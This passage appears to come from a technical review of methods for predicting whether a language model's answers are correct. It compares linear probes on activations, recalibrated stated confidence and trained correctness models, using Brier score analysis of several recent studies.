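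In one comparison of this kind, recalibration removed almost all of the probe's lead. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares two probes with four scores based on the model's output. Those four had calibration errors between 0.130 and 0.629 before recalibration, and Brier scores between 0.187 and 0.198 after Platt scaling. A linear probe had a Brier score of 0.184, only 0.003 better than the best of them, while a more complex probe had 0.196, worse than two of them. If the linear probe's estimates typically differ from those of the best output score by 0.1, an advantage of 0.003 would need more than 3,000 test questions to reach two standard errors.

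*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports larger gains for reasoning models. It splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the squared calibration error. Resolution is how much accuracy varies between confidence levels, and uncertainty is the score of a constant guess equal to the overall accuracy. Perfect recalibration would reduce the reliability term to zero but could not increase resolution. A probe with higher resolution than the stated confidence therefore provides information that recalibration cannot.

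The paper finds that stated confidence was systematically too high and had lower resolution than the probe, so the probe's gain came from both better calibration and higher resolution. In six of the tests, the probe's resolution was a substantial 28% to 59% of the uncertainty. But the paper's statement that the probe's calibration error was essentially zero does not hold in two other tests, where the probe's Brier scores were 0.076 and 0.116 and a constant guess would have scored 0.061 and 0.059. Those constant-guess scores imply that the model was right either about 94% or about 6% of the time, so a probe had little to gain and a calibration error could easily outweigh that gain.

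The best evidence that a probe can work on new tasks comes from Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*. They trained linear probes on models' activations for general trivia questions, taken after a model had processed the question but before it had written anything. The models came from three open families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted success on other kinds of knowledge questions, and outperformed the models' stated confidence. Stated confidence is often too high, however, so this result does not by itself show that the probes would outperform stated confidence after recalibration.

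A probe that works before the model has answered must be relying on the question, so it may simply be recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection* tests this possibility on looped language models, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times. In comparisons between answers to different questions, activations from early in the reasoning added little to a baseline of question difficulty, solution length and token confidence. They could still distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, which difficulty alone cannot do. These results measure only how well the scores rank answers, so they do not show that using the activations reduces squared error.

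*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether the useful information is specific to the model that gave the answer. It compares a probe on that model's activations with probes on another model's activations and on ordinary text embeddings. On mathematics questions, all three performed about equally well. On factual questions, the probe on the model's own activations did slightly better than the one on text embeddings, but for two of the three models it did about as well as the probe on another model's activations. A loss predictor can still benefit from such information, but a developer may be able to get much of the same benefit without access to the model's internals.

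### Separate correctness models

A correctness model is a language model trained to predict whether an answer is right, usually from the question and answer alone. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness better than Llama3-70B did. The researchers attribute this to Qwen2.5-72B's greater knowledge of the answers. If so, the gain comes from extra information, as when a hospital adds its doctors' observations to an X-ray model's output.

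To remove this benefit, they repeated the test without showing the answer. If each model had private knowledge of its own reliability, it should have predicted itself better than the other model could, but they found little sign of this. They also trained a general correctness model, which had a calibration error of at most 0.02 and beat the other methods they tried at separating right answers from wrong ones. These results suggest that the model is a useful predictor, but measuring its advantage over recalibrated confidence would require comparing their squared errors.

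Correctness models do not need activations, so developers can train them for commercial models whose internals are secret. But if the correctness model is better at the task, a developer could have it answer the questions instead. It makes more sense as a checker when it costs less to run than the original model or has access to facts that the original model lacks.

No stronger model is available to recognise the mistakes of the most capable models, so a correctness model would have to rely on regular patterns in their past errors, such as overconfidence on a certain kind of question. Michael and colleagues found differences between question sets that suggest the leading models of 2025 had such patterns. To measure how much a predictor could gain from them, researchers could recalibrate a frontier model's confidence and train a correctness model using the same labelled answers, then compare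 the squared errors of the two on a task that neither had used.
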